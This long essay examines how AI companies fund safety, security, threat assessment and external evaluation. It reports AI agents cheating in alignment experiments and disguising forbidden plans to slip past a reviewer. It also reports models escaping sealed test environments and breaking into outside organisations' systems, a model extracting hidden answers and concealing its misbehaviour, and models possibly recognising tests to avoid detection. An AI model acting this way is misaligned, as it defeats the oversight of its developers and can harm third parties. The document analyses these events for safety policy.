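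This went on for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, or (new score − old score)/(1 − old score). Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 63 percent but the geometric mean is 43 percent. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

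The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate audit using simulated conversations of up to five turns, the chosen methods beat the untreated models in almost every case. Training on several tests was important because methods developed against only one didn't generalise.

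Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems the researchers attempted. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent. But these two figures are hard to compare, because the agents' figure averages the winning methods from several runs, one of which involved more than 150 attempts, while the human figure averages six people's single proposals. Anthropic also reports that the best automated method for deception was 20 percent better than the best human one.

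The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores overstates the agents' performance, and that researchers at frontier companies might have done better. They see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

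Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but all of them had read the human research literature and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same published technique.

The low cost may matter more than how the agents compared with human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200. Even a company far behind the leaders could afford the search at that price.

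Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Using around 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the released model. They rejected any method that made the model better at recognising tests, which guards against models learning to hide. Unlike in the main experiments, Sonnet 5 could practise against the same simulated audit that produced its final score, so 65 percent may overstate how well the fix would work elsewhere.

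The agents sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score, though some agents disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but it warns that this might not be true of later models.

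All ten problems already had public tests, and customers would notice several of the problems, such as hallucination and prompt injection. So far, then, automation has reduced the effort needed for the alignment work that companies already had most reason to do. Work that people can't easily check is harder to automate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that AI researchers could produce a convincing safety assessment with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. The company would then train or release the next system believing it was safe. That could be worse than having no assessment, because a company that knows it has failed to produce one can still decide to wait.

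### Steps worth taking alone

AI Lab Watch argues that a responsible company should take some precautions whatever its rivals do, because the gain in safety outweighs the loss in competitiveness. For instance, the company should have its control measures ready by the time models could plausibly scheme. If it catches a model scheming, it should tell everyone and then either stop deploying the model or tighten its safeguards sharply. It should also share its safety research, to make powerful AI safer even when another company builds it.

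The post mostly doesn't defend these choices, but some are easier to defend than others. Sharing research helps even if rivals are determined to race, since a careless company may still use a free fix that doesn't slow it down. Control measures reduce the danger from the company's own systems, whatever anyone else does. Stopping deployment could set a company back much more, but it would do so only after finding strong evidence of danger. AI Lab Watch is less confident that a company should submit to outside reviews of its deployment decisions on its own, because the benefit may be small if no other company does.

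AI Lab Watch also describes a goal that no company could reach alone. The best plan its author has heard is to build AI systems that can outdo top human scientists and are trustworthy enough for people to defer to them, before anyone builds something far more intelligent. AI Lab Watch assumes that making them trustworthy would take five to ten years after the first systems that capable appear, and that the American government would have to hold everyone else back during that time. A careful company could start the research now, but it couldn't secure those years by spending more on alignment.

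### Does the research feed the race?

Critics object that alignment research makes products better and so speeds up the race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop it as a way of teaching models what people want, and it then helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for. AI Lab Watch concedes that some safety research improves capabilities, and Amodei, discussing his race to the top, makes the related concession that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

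The objection is strongest against work that customers already want, which a company would do anyway. An audit for hidden aims helps sales much less. AI Lab Watch suggests that a company can sometimes share research useful for both safety and capabilities with other developers instead of publishing it, and so get most of the benefit with little of the downside.

A company that learns how to supervise a more powerful system will probably deploy it sooner, because it has one less reason to wait. This is fine if the supervision works, but a method that only appears to work would speed up the race without reducing the danger. Extra alignment spending is therefore safer when the company also pays people to look for errors in its own safety research and is prepared to delay a model if they find any.

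### Who can afford it

Decker supports costly precautions, such as monitoring training more closely and delaying when something looks risky. But he expects companies to take them mainly for ideological reasons, and he says a company needs some market power and a lead over at least the trailing companies to afford them. If several companies sell equally good models at cost, one that takes on an extra expense has to either raise its prices and lose customers or keep its prices the same and lose money. A company with loyal customers and high profits can absorb the expense more easily.

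The leading companies can clearly afford the staff. If each of the 100 people Anthropic moved cost $2 million a year, which is only a guess, their pay would come to $200 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed. Losing the work they would otherwise have done is a bigger sacrifice. Giving a fifth of a company's chips to alignment would be harder still, since those chips could be serving customers or training the next model.

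Decker is therefore more persuasive about delays and large shares of computing power than about alignment research in general. A company doesn't need a lead to audit its models or publish what it finds, and automated research may make some of the work cheap enough for anyone. A lead also doesn't guarantee that a company will spend more on alignment. OpenAI had the strongest model on the market when it made its 20 percent pledge, but by Kahn's account its managers still turned down the team's requests for chips.

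## Security beyond what protects revenue

A careful developer can lose its lead if someone steals its model. Suppose it is six months ahead of a less careful rival and plans to spend four of those months testing a new model before using it widely. On the day the tests begin, a thief copies the weights and gives them to the rival, which eliminates the lead. The careful developer can still run its tests, but the rival can use the same model without testing it, so the four months no longer keep an untested model out of use. The rival also gets the model without the monitoring and usage limits that the developer runs on its own servers.

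The prospect of theft can do harm before anyone steals anything. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Their model doesn't include theft, but a company that expects theft to erase its lead has less reason to wait and more reason to use its AI system while nobody else has it.

Theft pays because running a model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the computing cost of using a finished model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Both figures are old, and training has become far more expensive since. Theft also can't be undone. The report counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.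 It cites news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

A company's lead depends on its weights and also on the techniques and know-how needed to build the next model, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) calls algorithmic insights. These are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. According to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, Amodei said in March 2025, while asking the American government for help, that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code and that spies might be succeeding in stealing them. A company that loses its weights but keeps its know-how may pull ahead again with its next model. If it protects only its weights, leaks of its know-how could cut its six-month lead to three months.

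### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 scale defines each security level by the attackers it is meant to stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and estimated how well each group could carry out 38 kinds of attack. They then listed the measures a company would probably need to stop each group. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND thanks Holden Karnofsky, among others, for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking.

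| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard security products, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Good industry practice everywhere, encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
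| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

A profit-seeking developer has good commercial reasons to aim for RAND's first three security levels. The fourth is different because a state can spend years developing tools and then use them against many targets at little extra cost. At that level, RAND advises against relying on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It recommends building the key protections into specialised hardware, which may require changes to how data centres are set up.

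In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. One difficulty is that customers need to reach a model online, while SL5 calls for weights with no outside connection except in production use. A company can much more easily isolate a model it keeps to itself than one it sells.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted that the weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND presents its lists of measures as a guide for security teams, not a standard that a company can pass, so a developer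 could adopt every SL4 measure and still lose its weights to an SL4 attacker.

### How far Anthropic says it has got

Anthropic describes its protections mostly in its own terms. It calls the current set ASL-3, which covers safeguards against misuse as well as security. Anthropic hopes these measures will keep it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal model weights, but says it can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

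Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the recommendations are more demanding. It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for two kinds of model. The first could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, create biological or chemical weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. The second could automate the work of top research teams. For the first kind, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises to complete ambitious research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. Neither plan commits Anthropic to reaching SL4.

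Anthropic put a good deal of work into security in 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning temporarily to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By Anthropic's account, the work began in early April, months before it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) nevertheless presented the transfers as current. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they put in about 38 person-years.

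Anthropic says its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Both changes are steps toward RAND's higher security levels, though they don't show which level the company reached.

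According to Mathur, Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had set up clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and that it planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) calls these clusters isolated, but Mathur calls them "highly restricted", and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes them in similar terms. The difference matters because a restricted cluster may still have a network connection, and SL5 calls for storage without one.

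Anthropic has been unsure about isolation. In May, it wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October, it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security and had run real workloads in some of them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It had not focused on comparable physical security, but it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

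Amodei also said in November that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count doesn't measure how serious the issues were or how many remain. Fixing thousands of minor faults may do less to protect the weights than closing one route that a capable attacker would use. Amodei added that AI tools were finding problems on this scale across the industry, so the figure may reflect the tools more than Anthropic's caution.

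All these claims come from Anthropic, which has reasons both to advertise its security and to keep the details from attackers. The company aims to complete most of its main list of security improvements by July 2027, but it thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Months before it finishes the work on that list, it could therefore have a model for which it recommends SL4.

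### Is it a sacrifice?

Much of a developer's security spending protects its profit, so it isn't clearly a sacrifice. For example, it can stop a criminal gang from stealing a model and reselling it to the developer's customers. But the most harmful thefts may have the least effect on profit. An intelligence service that secretly uses a stolen model for weapons research may not take away any customers, so the company has little commercial reason to pay for the defences that would stop it.

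Strong security can also reduce the lead it protects. Suppose tight restrictions slow a developer's research by 10 percent, so that it loses 1.2 months of its lead each year. If the lead is six months and a theft would wipe it out, the restrictions make competitive sense only if they lower the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. With a three-month lead, the threshold is 40 points. These numbers are made up, but they show why a company in a close race might stop well short of SL4 even though it values its secrets. Someone who also counts the harm to outsiders would accept the slower research for a much smaller reduction in risk.

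Nobody outside the companies seems to have a good estimate of how much stronger security slows their work. RAND expected SL4 to require much larger compromises on productivity and convenience than the lower levels, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would require the largest compromises. RAND thought better software could recover some of the loss by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic built prototypes partly to measure the loss in productivity, but its October update on them gives no figure.

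In its October stock-market filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). This may have been part of the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced in November, so adding the two could count the same weeks twice. A company that only wanted to protect its sales could have trained the model on schedule and improved security at the same time. The delay is therefore better evidence of a sacrifice than the number of faults Anthropic fixed, though the motive may still have been commercial, since a better model is also worth more to a thief.

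### Whether better security slows the race

Security slows rival companies and governments that would otherwise steal the leader's model, because they have to train their own, which takes time, chips and skilled people. The leader doesn't have to slow down, and it can use its lead for safety work, but it can equally well use it to earn more money or build the next model sooner.

Even perfect security preserves a lead only until a rival catches up on its own. Once another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, guarding the original no longer keeps that capability from careless users. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, as Transformer estimates, preventing theft of a model preserves a lead of at most about seven months.

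Secrecy can also make it harder for companies to slow down together, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Outside evaluators could help, but an evaluator with wide access might leak something. thezvi complains that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. A company could reduce this conflict by letting evaluators inspect models and records on its premises without taking copies, but they would still learn things rivals would like to know.

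Anthropic suggests in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that companies and governments bound by a credible shared safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. That would make SL4 much easier to reach in practice, because there would be fewer dangerous attackers to defend against. The suggestion seems optimistic about governments, which can continue spying on one another after signing an agreement.

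Strict security rules could also protect the leading companies from new competitors. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes this objection to Amodei's wider proposals for regulation, arguing that only rich, established companies could bear the burden. The objection has some force for security, because each of RAND's security levels costs much more than the one before. But a company that can't afford to protect a very dangerous model is poorly suited to build one, and governments could limit the strictest requirements to such models so that smaller developers wouldn't have to meet them.

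A more serious limit on one company's precautions is that a thief can choose another target. Suppose three companies have similar models and each faces an independent 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 27 percent. If one company cuts its own risk to 2 percent, that chance falls only to 21 percent, but if all three do so, it falls to 6 percent. A careful developer therefore has a reason to share the security tools it builds with its rivals, even those it distrusts, because a theft from any of them could give the thief a similar model.

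## Assessing threats and telling others about them

Developers have to test what a model can do to know how much security it needs. A developer that cared only about profit would do too little of this threat assessment, because it would pay for the tests and might lose sales over the results, while much of the benefit would go to others. Rivals training similar models, governments and possible victims all learn about the danger for free, a kind of benefit economists call a public good.

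Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious fault. The company would fix the fault if it found it, but the bad publicity would cost $200 million in sales. If nobody finds the fault, it does $1 billion of harm, of which the company has to pay $50 million. On average, testing and publishing costs the company $25 million and saves it $5 million, so it won't run the test, even though the test would prevent an average of $100 million of harm. If the company could keep the result secret, it would break even on the test. These numbers are invented, but similar incentives could lead a company to test more than it publishes.

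In a reply to a critic, reprinted by thezvi, Amodei writes that Anthropic saw concerning results in trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology. He says it therefore made its filters so strict that they also block legitimate biologists, and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser ones. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record, so he had reason to emphasize these losses. Still, a company that had never run the trials would have had less reason to adopt filters that frustrate its customers.

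### The steps of an assessment

A full assessment has roughly six steps:

1. Choose a threat, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of their own successors.
2. Test ability, by finding out whether the model could do the dangerous thing if it tried.
3. Test tendency, by finding out whether it would do so without instructions.
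4. Estimate the harm, given the model's ability and tendency and the safeguards around it.
5. Publish the result and the evidence for it.
6. Let outsiders check the work.

A company can go wrong at each step. It may choose to assess threats it already knows how to handle. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She works at METR, the nonprofit evaluator, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

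Once a model gets nearly everything right on an ability test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. A model's tendencies are harder to measure than its abilities, because it may have learned to behave well only in tests. Even when a model does misbehave, people can disagree about what that shows. According to Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. A badly configured test can explain how a model was able to break into a system, but it doesn't explain why the model did so.

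The estimate of harm is subject to all these uncertainties, and Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. A company can therefore reach a reassuring conclusion honestly and still be wrong, which is a good reason to let outsiders see its reasoning.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since at least October 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The reviews of the chapter on automated research are the most useful here because they show how much an outside reviewer can add.

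In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Most of its autonomy tests were no longer informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in such a small sample. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced any researchers.

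By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests were becoming less useful, according to Benzinga (2026). METR read a private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was therefore accurate about the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to two, or that its uncertainty was much larger than its distance from two.

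In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In October, according to thezvi's summary, METR had similarly questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

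The criticism matters even though METR agreed with the result. A company will probably use the same method on its next model, and a weak argument that happens to lead to the right conclusion about a fairly safe model may lead to the same conclusion about a dangerous one.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

On the same day, METR published a second, more ambitious study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assessed whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in the research, and whether anything was likely to stop it soon.

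The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic kept some especially sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases refused to provide relevant data.

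METR's main measure was an index that combines many test scores into one number. The index was Anthropic's version of one built by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's published estimate was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders who test only released models could therefore have missed part of the acceleration.

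METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It very tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and Anthropic's staff said they used AI mostly as an assistant. This supports METR's earlier objection that research could speed up a great deal before AI replaced any researchers.

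In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if coding takes up half of a project and becomes 12 times as fast, the project still takes 54 percent as long, so it is less than twice as fast.

Infobae also reports several limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But the figure could understate future progress if automating more of the research speeds up that research further. METR saw no major bottleneck to more progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several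 times during the study and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

The biggest limitation for readers is that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment on difficult questions. They have some reason to, since METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In August, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't depend on any one company's goodwill to survive, but it still needs a company's goodwill to see that company's internal information.

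### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access close to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that promised independent external auditors or evaluators. That commitment is looser, since it doesn't mention employee-like access.

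In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The next month, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the company's closer arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes these agreements in detail.

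| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope, and Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, and publishing what employees say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
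| OpenAI, METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but says the arrangements fall far short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, they can talk only to certain people, and nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called this a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it.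 The three may hold a grudge, but the written terms support much of what they say.

A narrow assessment can mislead readers even when every finding is correct. If an assessor examines one training run and finds nothing wrong, readers may conclude that the company as a whole has no problems. Assessors such as Apollo and METR can reduce this risk by stating what they couldn't check. A company could reduce it more by letting the assessor choose what to examine.

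Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Accenture would risk a valuable partnership by publishing something damaging. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR has less to lose financially, but Anthropic still chose it, and a company that expects criticism can choose a gentler evaluator next time.

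Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far, though it hasn't yet shown how it will use its power to redact. METR's November study was heavily redacted, but it began under an earlier agreement, so those redactions aren't conclusive. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be better evidence.

### Tests that harm outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude models had left supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations. Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their models. The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in the tests.

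These incidents complicate the case for more testing. An assessor learns most about a dangerous ability by giving a model a realistic chance to use it, but realism also makes an escape likely to do damage. A careful developer therefore has to spend money on isolating and monitoring its tests as well as running them. That expense gives a profit-seeking company another reason to test too little, or to test carelessly and let outsiders bear the risk.

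The incidents did at least provide evidence about how models behave when nobody intends them to attack anything. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR then began looking into Anthropic's cases. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training afterwards. But a developer can't count on real accidents for information, because a more capable model might do far more damage before anyone stops it.

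Evaluators can cause harm too. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but attackers had targeted METR itself. In March, somebody stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that knows a developer's secrets needs security close to the developer's own, because thieves will otherwise target the evaluator.

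### What to share

A sensible rule is to share safety techniques widely, share demonstrations of danger with care, and never share the weights of a dangerous model.

Safety techniques are the easiest information to share, yet companies share less than they could. Cotra says that researchers at AI companies study their competitors' papers and risk reports to learn how they train and monitor models, but that these documents rarely give enough detail to copy the methods. Social and legal obstacles make private exchanges difficult, so most of the learning has to happen in public. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated more directly by running their own safety tests on each other's public models and publishing the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were aligned as well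 as its own or better, something a company wouldn't normally say about a competitor.

Demonstrations of danger are harder to judge, because evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. Karnofsky worries that impressive demonstrations attract more money to the field and encourage rivals to go faster. METR's November study could have had that effect. The study warned that Anthropic's research was accelerating, but investors could also learn from it that Anthropic was improving its products twice as fast as before, and it appeared two weeks before the company listed on the stock market. That could have helped the share sale even if nobody planned it.

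But without such evidence, rivals and governments have little reason to give anything up. An executive who says privately that the danger is serious sounds much like one who wants to slow a competitor down. Public evidence can change minds. thezvi reports that after METR's study, many forecasters expected very powerful AI sooner, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", though thezvi thinks some of them overreacted. These people were already worried, so their reaction doesn't show that a sceptical government would respond the same way, but it would need at least this much evidence.

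Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable argument for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding results, since a rival can't copy a technique from a number that measures how well it worked. McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, so a company with no interest in safety might have redacted the same passages.

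Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. She accepts that some redactions are necessary. thezvi suggests that Congress should ask for METR's full report, which would let at least some people outside the industry see the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's rivals. This might be best for the most sensitive material, although Congress leaks, and few of its members could judge the evidence without expert help.

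## How to act when the evidence of risk is ambiguous

Even a developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes everything will often get results that could justify either going ahead or waiting. More tests help if there is too little data, but they help much less if the model detects that it is being tested, or if experts agree about what the model did but disagree about what it means.

### Why the results are unclear

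All three problems came up when METR examined one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it scored the cheating:

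| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR had estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, with the cheating excluded, the top is nearly 900 times the bottom, because METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. More long tasks would reduce that noise, but they wouldn't settle whether a model that finds a forbidden shortcut has shown ability or failed the test.

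METR also saw Sol reason about the environment it was in, which raises the question of whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Later in the summer, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test during which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and gave its models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of these tests and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The result could mean that Astra is better behaved or that it is better at recognising tests.

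Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes a certain test 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one passes 10 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls below 3 percent. But if a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and always passes when it does, the chance falls only to about 13 percent.

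Experts can also agree on a result but disagree about what it means. Sol sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour, and METR called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably detect worse ones too. METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, Astra's perfect record in the trap tests might be a sign that it has learned to avoid detection, rather than that it behaves well.

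Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was less reassured by OpenAI's incidents. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that he blamed very bad security and sloppy training for the models' behaviour. Both views could be right, because a company can train its models badly and still be good at noticing the results. But METR's reassurance covers only behaviour that OpenAI was monitoring. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's monitoring hadn't covered every training run and every use of a model with tools.

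### Waiting for proof of danger

A developer can decide in advance what to do when results are unclear. Four rules are common, and companies often mix them.

| Rule | What the developer does while results are unclear | What would change its course |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed until danger is shown | Trains and releases on schedule | Clear evidence of danger |
| Act as if the model is dangerous when nobody can rule it out | Adds the safeguards a dangerous model would need | Evidence that the model isn't that capable |
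| Require a safety case first | Keeps the model at its current stage | A good argument that the next stage is safe enough |
| Release early and learn | Tries something on a small scale and watches | Problems that appear in use |

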